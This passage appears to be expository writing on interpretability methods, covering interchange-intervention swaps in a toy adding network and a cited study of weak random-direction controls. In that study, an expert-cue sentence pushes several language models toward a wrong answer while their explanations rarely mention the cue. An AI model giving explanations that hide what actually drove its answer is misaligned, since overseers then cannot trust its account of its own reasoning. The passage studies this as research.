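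In the adding network with output h2, a linear probe can read x + y from h1, from h2 − h3, or from a mixture of the two. With a very small penalty on large weights, training gives approximately

(2/3)·h1 + (1/3)·h2 − (1/3)·h3,

which equals x + y on every input. If we swap along this direction with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the activations become (9, 9, 0) and the output changes from 6 to 9. C+ predicts 12. Every swap moves the output in the predicted direction but only half as far. A researcher who checked only the direction of the change would see strong support for C+, although the IIA is just 6.7%.

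A common control is to move the activations by a similar amount in a random direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that this control can be too lenient. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the cue when explaining their choice. He wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

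In one model, a linear direction recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a comparable random direction. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which answer the cue had named and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on identifying the cue correctly.

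Scrambled labels are a useful control for any direction fitted to a concept, but the sizes of the interventions also need checking. Swaps along two directions of length 1 can change the activations by different amounts, because inputs vary more along some directions than others. In a fourth model, one measure passed its control, but the real and control interventions differed in size. The experiment also changed both the answer that the cue named and whether the cue agreed with the model's answer, so either change could have produced the result.
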